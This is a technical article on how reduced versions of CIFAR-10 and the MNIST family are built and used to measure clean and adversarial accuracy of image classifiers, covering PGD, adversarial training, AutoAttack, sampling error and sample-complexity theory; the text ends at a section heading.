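# Reduced CIFAR-10 and MNIST-family datasets as robustness benchmarks: how limited training data changes clean and adversarial accuracy

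## Clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy and the datasets that are reduced

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers compare classifiers on public benchmarks. Each benchmark has a training set, from which the classifier learns, and a separate test set, on which researchers count its correct answers. Two of the best known are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. A reduced dataset is a benchmark from which researchers have removed training images, and sometimes test images. Some do this to save computing time, and others to measure the effect of scarce data.

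An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel an image by altering it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST network that classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. Accuracy on unaltered images does not measure this weakness, so robustness studies report two figures for each model. Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy, also called robust accuracy, is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit.

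### Perturbations and budgets

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so every value lies between 0 and 1. The image is then a list $x$ of $d$ values. A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of the same length, and the altered image is $x+\delta$, whose values must also stay between 0 and 1.

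The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, limits the size of $\delta$. "Size" needs a norm, and two are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_j\delta_j^2}.$$

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to $\varepsilon$. An L2 budget limits the overall size of the change, measured by its Euclidean norm, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many.

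On MNIST the usual L-infinity budget is 0.3, which is about 76 of the 255 grey levels and easy to see. On CIFAR-10 it is 8/255, or 8 levels in each colour channel: a value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Many CIFAR-10 papers also use an L2 budget of 0.5. Spent on a single value, that is a change of 127 levels. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 2.3 levels each. (A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8 levels has an L2 length of about 1.74, so the two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different attacks.)

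The budgets are conventions, meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label reliably. MNIST's budget of 0.3 is more than half of that limit. The convention is less settled for MNIST's relatives. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, trained models on Fashion-MNIST against a budget of 8/255, about a tenth of MNIST's 0.3. An adversarial accuracy on one of these datasets is therefore hard to interpret without the budget and the norm.

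### The two accuracies as formulas

Let $f(x)$ be the class that the model assigns to image $x$, and let the test set contain $m$ images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

$$A_{\text{adv}}(\varepsilon)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i],$$

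where $p$ is 2 or $\infty$ and the minimum runs over valid images only. The minimum makes this a worst case: one harmful perturbation within the budget is enough to turn an image's 1 into a 0.

True adversarial accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation $\delta=0$, which leaves the image unchanged, is always within the budget. An image that the model misclassifies without any perturbation therefore counts as an error in both measures, so every term of the second sum is at most the matching term of the first. Adversarial accuracy can only fall or stay level as $\varepsilon$ grows, since a larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one does. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat the two figures as points on one curve, which gives adversarial accuracy as a function of $\varepsilon$ and starts at clean accuracy when $\varepsilon=0$.

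Clean and adversarial accuracy can be equal. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has 10% clean accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set, and its adversarial accuracy is also 10% because no attack can change its output.

The inequality applies to one model on one set of test images, so it does not determine whether training for robustness raises or lowers clean accuracy, which is a comparison between two models. Published results can also appear to violate it. If an attack starts from a random perturbation and never checks the original image, a few images that the model originally misclassified may be classified correctly by chance, and the measured adversarial accuracy can end up slightly above the clean accuracy. The same can happen if someone counts the predictions that an attack failed to change rather than those that remained correct, because some unchanged predictions were wrong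 to begin with.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2021) that computing adversarial accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice nobody can do it for large ones. An attack searches for a harmful perturbation and may miss one that exists, so measured adversarial accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget alters the correct prediction, is a lower bound, often a very loose one.

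### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses a loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with label $y$. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, while PGD holds $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to increase it. For an L-infinity budget, PGD runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point $x^0$ within the budget around the original image.
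2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each value the direction that increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in its direction.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then check whether the model misclassifies the result.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

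$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\right).$$

For example, a CIFAR-10 pixel might have a value of 100, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the random start is 97 and the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. The one-step attack mentioned above, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes one change of the full $\varepsilon$ instead of repeated small steps.

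Adversarial accuracy depends a good deal on how long the attack searches. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network, trained to resist attacks, that had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its adversarial accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Part of the reason may be that seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel value by at most 14 levels, while the permitted range is 16 levels wide. On MNIST, the accuracy of their network fell from 98.8% on clean images to 93.2% under 40 steps from one random start, and to 89.3% under 100 steps from twenty random starts.

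They also tried transferred attacks, in which the attacker computes the altered images on one model and applies them to another. Such attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. The CIFAR-10 network was 64.2% accurate on seven-step PGD images from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% accurate, just below its clean accuracy, on images from a copy trained only on unaltered images.

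### Adversarial training

Standard training fits a model to unaltered training images only. Adversarial training fits it to the worst altered version of each training image that an attack can find within the budget. With $n$ training images, the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i).$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and PGD is the usual way to approximate it. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate. The program takes a small batch of training images, runs PGD on each against the current model, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and moves on to the next batch. Each update makes the old perturbations out of date, so the program computes new ones every time it reuses an image. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST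 and seven steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10. With seven attack steps for every parameter update, training takes about eight times as much computation, which is one reason to consider a smaller dataset.

The case for this procedure is mostly empirical. The loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training, and the resulting networks withstood attacks not used in training. Under Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss, but the theorem assumes smooth functions and exact maxima, and neural networks don't meet these conditions. The procedure also needed large networks, because small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image, although they learned well from unaltered images.

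The goal of the formula is low loss on the whole population of images, which the $n$ training images only approximate. Adversarial training repeatedly alters those images but draws no new ones from the population. Reducing $n$ therefore makes the approximation worse for both standard and adversarial training, though perhaps not equally.

### AutoAttack

By 2020 the literature contained many defences that had looked strong against their inventors' version of PGD and then failed against someone else's. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of this to PGD's fixed step size, which the experimenter has to guess, and to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds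 it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy had 79.7% accuracy under an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, but only 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's output scores are scaled up. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

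Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower adversarial accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. On MNIST, the strongest of the four attacks was most often Square Attack, which does not use gradients, so relying on gradient-based attacks alone is especially risky there.

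AutoAttack became the usual test largely because the public leaderboard RobustBench adopted it, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the benchmark's standard tool. As of April 2026, a model with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% adversarial accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255. The top entry, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% adversarial accuracy.

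AutoAttack's figures are still only upper bounds on adversarial accuracy. For one model, Croce and colleagues lowered the figure from AutoAttack's 18.5% to 7.4% by running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one. Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and that a ranking of defences at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Both objections matter for reduced datasets. If an attack misses more adversarial examples on models trained with little data than on models trained with plenty, the curve of adversarial accuracy against training-set size will have the wrong shape.

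### The full datasets

All five datasets below have ten classes.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28×28, grey | handwritten digits |
| QMNIST | 60,000 | 60,000 | 28×28, grey | the same digits, reconstructed, with a larger test set |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28×28, grey | clothing, shoes and bags |
| KMNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28×28, grey | cursive Japanese characters |
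| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32×32, colour | animals and vehicles |

MNIST dates from the early 1990s. Its makers took digits written by US Census Bureau employees and high-school students, shrank each to fit a 20×20 box and centred it in a 28×28 frame. They prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the lost procedure closely enough to restore the other 50,000, and called the result QMNIST. A small network trained on MNIST made errors on 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the restored ones. They also found that the first 5,001 official test images come from students and the remaining 4,999 from just 48 Census employees, whose writing is much cleaner, so keeping only the first half of the test set makes it harder.

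Clean accuracy on MNIST is so high that, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the dataset is widely considered too easy for present research. Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST are meant to be harder replacements in the same file format. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) uses product photographs from the online shop Zalando, in classes such as pullover, coat, shirt and ankle boot. A support vector machine scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature* (Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues, 2018) takes the KMNIST characters from 35 books printed in the 18th century. An 18-layer network scored 99.56% on MNIST and 97.82% on KMNIST.

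Fashion-MNIST is hard because items such as a shirt and a coat can look alike at 28×28 pixels, even to a person. KMNIST characters are legible to someone who reads the script, but a single class may contain several quite different written forms, and a small enough training subset could miss one of them.

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset of a collection of 80 million tiny images. The dataset has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image has 3,072 values, compared with 784 for the MNIST family. The training images come in five files of 10,000, and the classes are not spread evenly across the files, so a single file is a slightly unbalanced subset.

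Removing images from such a training set should lower clean accuracy, but the questions are how fast it falls and whether adversarial accuracy falls faster, more slowly, or at some sizes not at all. Another question is whether a result found with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images still holds with 50,000.

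## How reduced training and test sets are built

"Reduced CIFAR-10" refers to different subsets of CIFAR-10 in different papers. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses 4,000 training images, while *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (Operiano, Pora and colleagues, 2021) uses 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Other researchers keep 500 images or compare a series of sizes. They also differ in how long they train and how carefully they tune, which can matter as much as the number of images. On one 500-image training set, better settings alone raised clean accuracy by about 12 points.

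### Drawing the training images

The simplest method is to pick images at random from the whole training set, as Cubuk and colleagues did. This leaves the classes slightly uneven. In a random draw of 500 CIFAR-10 images, each class has 50 on average with a standard deviation of about 7, so the smallest class typically has around 40 images and the largest around 60. In a draw of 4,000, the unevenness hardly matters because the standard deviation is about 18 around an average of 400.

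Most robustness studies take the same number of images from every class. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, built a 500-image training set by drawing 50 of the 5,000 training images in each CIFAR-10 class. Operiano and colleagues kept 1,000 training and 100 test images per CIFAR-10 class, and cut MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST to the same totals of 10,000 training and 1,000 test images. These subsets contain a fifth of CIFAR-10's training images, a sixth of the other datasets' training images, and a tenth of each test set.

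To study how accuracy changes with training set size, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, built nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers, with more than 600,000 training images). They kept the classes balanced, and each larger subset contained all the smaller ones. An easy way to build such subsets is to shuffle the images of each class once and then, for a subset of $n$ images in ten classes, take the first $n/10$ from each.

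Nesting the training subsets, so that each larger one contains the smaller ones, makes neighbouring sizes easier to compare. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 images only adds 1,000 images, whereas with independent draws an unusually good set of 1,000 might beat an unusually poor set of 2,000. The drawback is that an unrepresentative small subset is part of every larger one, so it can shift several points of the curve in the same direction and make the curve look smoother than the evidence warrants. Building several nested series from different shuffles would fix this, but each series needs its own training runs.

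Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, divided the CIFAR-10 training set by 1, 2, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40, which gives subsets of 50,000, 25,000, 10,000, 6,250, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 images. For MNIST they went up to a divisor of 500, or 120 images. Dividing this way puts more of the sizes at the small end, where each added image changes accuracy most. The choice of range also matters, because the ranking of standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could change at 100 images. They left CIFAR-10 divisors above 50 out of their results because accuracy there was only 20–50%.

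### The 4,000-image and 500-image versions of CIFAR-10

Cubuk and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 to speed up AutoAugment, their search for good augmentation policies. These policies are rules for randomly altering training images, such as by rotating them or shifting their colours. To score each policy, the program trains a small network from scratch and measures its accuracy on separate images. The search scored about 15,000 policies in 5,000 hours on a graphics processor, or roughly 20 minutes per policy. Using all 50,000 images for the same number of passes would have taken about 12 times as long.

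4,000 images seem to be enough to search for augmentation policies. *Faster AutoAugment* (2019), a later search method that needs less compute, reached a 3.7% test error on CIFAR-10 with policies found on 4,000 images and 3.8% with policies found on 50,000. This 0.1-point difference is well within the noise of a 10,000-image test. Both figures measure clean accuracy, though, so they don't show that 4,000 images are enough to choose a defence against attacks.

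Cubuk and colleagues also trained final models on the same 4,000 images. They took that size from research on semi-supervised learning, where the other 46,000 images are usually available without their labels. They did not use those 46,000 images, so their models learned from less data than semi-supervised models with 4,000 labeled images.

In *Tune It or Don't Use It*, Brigato, Barz and colleagues (2021) objected that results are not directly comparable when each study draws its own random training images, and published a fixed selection for everyone to use. It has 50 images per class, 500 in all, for training and validation together. The test set is all 10,000 test images of ciFAIR-10, a corrected version of CIFAR-10. *HydraMix* (2025) describes cutting ciFAIR-10 to a handful of training images per class as standard procedure.

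*Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022) reports that about 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images, or some 330, are duplicates of training images. ciFAIR-10, a corrected version of the dataset, replaces these test images with new ones of the same kind. The full CIFAR-10 training set contains duplicates of all 330, but a random 500-image subset contains duplicates of only about three. Part of any drop in accuracy from the full set to the subset may therefore come from losing the duplicates.

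Duplicates can't raise clean accuracy much, because a good model classifies most of those test images correctly anyway, but they could have a larger effect on adversarial accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues list an adversarially trained network with 100% adversarial accuracy on its training images and 45.8% on the test images. If that network also classified all 330 duplicates correctly under attack, its adversarial accuracy on the remaining test images would be about 44%, nearly two points lower. This difference is an upper estimate, since near-duplicates may be harder to classify than exact copies.

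### Whether training gets longer as the data shrink

One pass through the training set is an epoch. With $n$ images, $E$ epochs and batches of $B$ images, the program updates the model's parameters about

$$U=\frac{nE}{B}$$

times. For batches of 128 and 200 epochs, that is about 78,000 updates on the full CIFAR-10 training set and about 2,000 on 1,250 images. Someone who keeps the number of epochs fixed has therefore cut the training as well as the data, and a low accuracy at the small end might come from either.

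Raghunathan and colleagues trained for 200 epochs at every training-set size, and Clarysse and colleagues trained for 100. Raghunathan and colleagues found that every model classified all the unaltered training images correctly, and that most of the adversarially trained ones also classified more than 98% of the attacked training images correctly. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to explain their curve, although test accuracy can still change after a model has fitted its training set.

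Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, multiplied the number of epochs by the reduction factor, so 200 epochs on 50,000 images become 8,000 epochs on 1,250 images and the number of updates stays the same. This isolates the effect of the data much better than keeping the number of epochs fixed, but it removes the saving in computing time that leads many people to reduce a dataset.

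They did not keep the rule in a second experiment, which added synthetic images to the original 50,000. It used 3,000 epochs at every size, so computation grew with the data. The results of the two experiments therefore do not quite form one continuous curve. The extra computation probably had only a modest effect, because increasing computation alone helped much less than adding data.

In the AutoAugment search, Cubuk and colleagues trained each small network for 120 epochs on 4,000 images, which is as many image presentations as 9.6 epochs on the full set. They found that, for a given training time, more epochs on fewer images worked better than fewer epochs on more images. Matching the number of updates across training-set sizes hardly matters for such a search, because its only aim is to rank policies with little compute. A study of scarce data, however, needs either matched updates or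 some evidence that longer training at the small sizes would not change the results.

### Retuning at each size

Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter chooses before training. Two important ones are the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero and so limits how closely the model can fit its training images. Values that work well with 50,000 training images may work poorly with 500.

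Brigato and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on 500 images. It reached about 46% clean accuracy with a typical learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, and about 58% with the best combination they found. The good settings lay close to others at which training failed completely, so a coarse search might easily miss them. A researcher who kept the usual settings from the full dataset would have wrongly attributed the 12-point difference to the lack of data.

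Batch size also needs to suit the size of the reduced training set. Brigato and colleagues tried batches of 10, 25 and 50 images. A single batch of 256 images, the size Prach and Lampert used, would hold more than half of a 500-image training set.

Retuning also affects comparisons between standard and adversarial training. Clarysse and colleagues trained four further networks both ways on 500 images, and settled on a weight decay of 0.01 to 0.03 for standard training but 0.0001 for adversarial training. A single shared value would have left one method badly tuned. They tuned both methods for adversarial accuracy, which suits their study but means that standard training might reach higher clean accuracy than they report. For their main CIFAR-10 curve, they list one pair of settings per training method, not one per training-set size.

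Schmidt and colleagues wanted to learn about the dataset rather than any particular model. At each training-set size, they trained models with several perturbation budgets and, on some datasets, several network sizes, and plotted the best result. The plotted points may therefore come from models with different settings. Taking the best of several test results also raises the plotted values slightly, because the best result is often partly due to luck.

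A reduced training set may also require a smaller network. Operiano and colleagues used ResNet-34, a 34-layer network, on full CIFAR-10, but switched to networks of at most ten blocks on the reduced version because so few images cannot train a deep network effectively. That is reasonable, but it means any difference between their full and reduced results reflects the combined effect of changing the training images, the network and the test images.

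### Whether the validation set shrinks too

Researchers choose hyperparameters using a validation set of labelled images kept out of both training and testing. If someone trains on 500 images and tunes on 5,000, the result depends on 5,500 labels.

Brigato and colleagues included validation images in their total of 500. While tuning, they used about 300 images for training and about 200 for validation, and then trained the final model on all 500 with the chosen settings. They also rescaled the images using the average and spread of the pixel values in those 500 alone, so the removed images had no influence.

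A validation set of 200 images is very noisy. At 58% accuracy, the uncertainty is almost seven percentage points either way, so the choice among the 250 combinations that Brigato and colleagues tried must depend partly on chance. A large validation set would give a better estimate of the accuracy possible with 500 training images and ideal tuning, while a small one is closer to the position of someone who has only 500 labelled images. Both are sensible experiments, but they can give different accuracies for the same "500-image" dataset.

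Holding out images for validation also shrinks the training set, even when the dataset isn't described as reduced. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) set aside 20% of the training images in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, leaving 40,000 for training on CIFAR-10 and 48,000 on MNIST.

### Reduced test sets

Removing training images changes the model. Removing test images leaves the model alone and only makes the measurement less precise.

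Test sets are usually reduced because attacks take so much compute. Gupta and colleagues used the same 1,000 test images to test ten sizes of each network at a range of perturbation budgets, with both PGD and AutoAttack. They note that the compute needed grows in proportion to the number of images and rises steeply with model size. Other attacks need even more. Clarysse and colleagues tried covering every possible 2×2 patch of an image, which took about 900 runs of the network per image. On 10,000 images, that would be about nine million runs for one model.

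If the test images are a random sample, the measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $m$ images has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}}.$$

For 50% accuracy on 1,000 test images, the standard error is 0.0158, so the 95% confidence interval extends 3.1 percentage points either way. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, $m$, so ten times as many images make it about 3.2 times narrower.

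| Measured accuracy | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±4.4 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 points |
| 90% | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points | ±0.6 points |
| 98% | ±1.2 points | ±0.9 points | ±0.3 points |

The formula works for both clean and adversarial accuracy, but it fails near 0% and 100%. A model with standard training may classify none of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives an upper limit of about 0.4%.

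These intervals describe accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The interval for the same model's score on the full 10,000-image test set is slightly narrower, about 2.9 points either way at 50% accuracy, because the 1,000 images are a tenth of that set. Taking equal numbers from each class also narrows the interval slightly.

None of this applies if the sample isn't random. For example, the first 1,000 MNIST test images all come from the harder half of the test set, which was written by students. Accuracy on them would be lower on average than on the full test set, and a confidence interval would not show this bias.

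The intervals also don't account for errors that the attack failed to find. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, increasing PGD from seven steps to twenty lowered adversarial accuracy by 4.2 points, more than the sampling uncertainty from 1,000 images. Twenty steps on 1,000 images take less than a third of the computation of seven steps on 10,000, so a strong attack on fewer images is often the better choice when computing time is limited. Clean accuracy takes little computation, so researchers can measure it on all 10,000 images, as long as they also report it for the 1,000 they attacked.

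### Comparing two models on the same images

Suppose model A classifies 520 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and model B 490. If each model had its own random test set, A's lead of 3.0 points would have a margin of error of ±4.4 points and could easily be due to chance.

If both models face the same test images, the comparison can be much sharper. Most images are easy for both or hard for both, and such images say nothing about which model is better. Let $b$ be the number of images that only A classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only B does. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/m$, and its 95% interval is approximately

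$$\frac{b-c}{m}\pm\frac{1.96}{m}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{m}}.$$

Suppose both models are right on 430 images and both wrong on 420, while only A is right on 90 and only B on 60. The difference is still 3.0 points, but the interval is now ±2.4 points (0.6 to 5.4), which excludes zero. The interval narrows more when the models agree more often. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 500 images instead of 150, and the interval would be as wide as before.

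The same formula applies to the gap between one model's clean and adversarial accuracy. Any image the model classifies correctly under a worst-case attack is also classified correctly without it, so $c$ is zero. If clean accuracy is 50% and adversarial accuracy is 30%, the 20-point gap has an interval of about 2.5 points either way.

It is worth converting percentages back into images. In one comparison, Operiano and colleagues attacked only the test images that their baseline network had classified correctly, which was half of the 1,000. The attack fooled 22.40% of them for their best network and 22.80% for a rival. On 500 images that is 112 against 114. A difference of two images is never convincing, whatever the pattern of agreement. Fast adversarial training, by contrast, had 43.80%, or 219 images, and a gap of that size is far beyond test-sampling noise. (An accuracy from a single count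 on 1,000 images should also be a whole number of tenths of a percent. Some of their adversarial accuracies, such as 63.17%, are not, so some averaging or a different number of images must lie behind them.)

### Which images, which seed

A paired interval like the one above compares only two trained models. It does not show that A's training *method* is better, because training on a different set of 500 images might have reversed the order.

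Results also vary with the draw of training images and with the randomness of training itself. A training program starts from random parameters and shuffles the images, and a number called the seed determines how. Clarysse and colleagues drew one subset per size and trained on it with three seeds, so their error bars show only the randomness of training. Cubuk and colleagues likewise averaged five runs on the same 4,000 images. In *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), each seed also selects a new class-balanced subset of 2,000 or 5,000 images, so the spread of the results includes both kinds of variation.

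Raghunathan and colleagues averaged results over two trials for most set sizes and five trials for 1,250 images, where results are likely to vary most. They do not say whether each trial used different images. Schmidt and colleagues do not say how many draws or seeds they used when describing their experiments.

Suppose a researcher draws $R$ subsets of one size, trains with $K$ seeds on each, and tests every model on the same $m$ images. If the three kinds of variation are roughly independent, the variance of the average accuracy is about

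$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{RK}+\sigma^2_{\text{test}},$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation from one source. Extra seeds shrink only the middle term. Extra subsets shrink the first two, and only extra test images shrink the last.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across training subsets and 1.0 point across seeds. The standard error from training is then 1.6 points with three seeds on one subset, but 1.0 with one seed on each of three subsets, although both plans take three training runs. The results from the first plan also differ only through the seed, so their spread understates the error. At 50% accuracy, testing adds a standard error of 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 0.5 with 10,000. In this example, a researcher with three subsets and 1,000 test images would reduce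 the error more by testing on all 10,000 than by training any number of extra models.

As random subsets grow, their results become more alike partly because they share more images, which limits how well redrawing can measure sampling variation. Two random 500-image subsets of CIFAR-10 share about five images, while two subsets of 25,000 share about half. At 50,000 there is only one possible draw, so the spread is zero, although a freshly collected set of 50,000 photographs would surely give a somewhat different accuracy.

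### The recipes side by side

| Source | Images | Draw and repeats | Training and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN at a series of sizes | balanced, nested | best of several training budgets and network sizes |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | CIFAR-10: 1,250 to 50,000; MNIST: 120 to 60,000 | two trials; five for CIFAR-10 at 1,250 | 200 epochs at every size |
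| Clarysse and colleagues | CIFAR-10 at several sizes, including 500 | balanced, one subset per size, three seeds | 100 epochs; tuned for adversarial accuracy |
| Operiano and colleagues | 10,000 training and 1,000 test images from each of four datasets | balanced | smaller networks than on the full data |
| Cubuk and colleagues | 4,000 from CIFAR-10 | random, one subset, five runs | 120 epochs during the search |
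| Brigato and colleagues | 500 from CIFAR-10, including validation; 10,000 ciFAIR-10 test images | balanced, published selection | 500 epochs; 250 combinations of settings |
| Prach and Lampert | subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | a range of sizes | epochs multiplied by the reduction factor; learning rate tuned |
| Gupta and colleagues | 80% of MNIST and CIFAR-10 for training; 1,000 test images | fixed test subset | 1,000 epochs; tuned on the other 20% |

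A report on a reduced dataset should let someone else rebuild it and judge its noise:

- Give the number of training, validation and test images, and publish their index numbers in the original dataset.
- Say whether the classes are balanced and whether larger subsets contain the smaller ones.
- State the epochs, batch size and number of updates at each size.
- List the settings retuned at each size, and say whether clean or adversarial accuracy decided the choice.
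- Count subsets and seeds separately.
- Give the norm, budget, attack and number of steps, with clean accuracy on the same test images.
- When comparing two models, report how many images each one alone classified correctly.

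## Theory: why adversarial accuracy can need more training examples

The sample complexity of a learning task is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy. If it is higher for adversarial accuracy than for clean accuracy, a reduced dataset may have enough images for a model to learn to classify ordinary test images but too few for it to learn to classify attacked ones. Theorists have proved that this difference in sample complexity exists for certain artificial kinds of data. Its size varies enormously with the kind of data, and for some kinds there is no difference.

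### The Gaussian model

Besides their subsampling experiments, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a mathematical model with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. An "image" is a list of $d$ numbers. The average image of class $+1$ is an unknown vector $\mu$, and that of class $-1$ is its opposite, $-\mu$. To produce an example, nature flips a fair coin for the label $y$ and adds independent Gaussian noise to every value:

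$$x = y\mu + \sigma g,\qquad g\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The vector $\mu$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which makes $d^{1/4}$ about 7.4, so the noise in any one value can easily exceed the signal.

Suppose $\|\mu\|_2=\sqrt d$ and $\sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$ for a certain constant $c$. Then, with high probability, a single training example $(x,y)$ gives a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy. The classifier labels each new image $x'$ by the sign of $\langle yx,x'\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching values. Each value gives only weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates because over $d$ values the signal in the sum grows like $d$, while the main part of the noise grows only like $\sigma^2\sqrt d$.

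**Adversarial accuracy, upper bound.** Under the same conditions, with a suitable constant, let the classifier use the average of $y_ix_i$ over $n$ examples instead. For an L-infinity budget of at most $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, one example still gives 99% adversarial accuracy. For larger budgets, up to $\tfrac14$, it is enough to have

$$n\ \ge\ c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

**Adversarial accuracy, lower bound.** Now let nature draw $\mu$ at random from $\mathcal N(0,I)$, with $\sigma=c_1d^{1/4}$. For every learning algorithm, the expected adversarial error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ whenever

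$$n\ \le\ c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}.$$

With two classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of one half. The lower bound holds for neural networks as well as linear classifiers, even with unlimited computing power. At a fixed perturbation budget, the number of examples needed for adversarial accuracy grows roughly like $\sqrt d$, while one example is enough for clean accuracy at any $d$.

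### Why one example is too few

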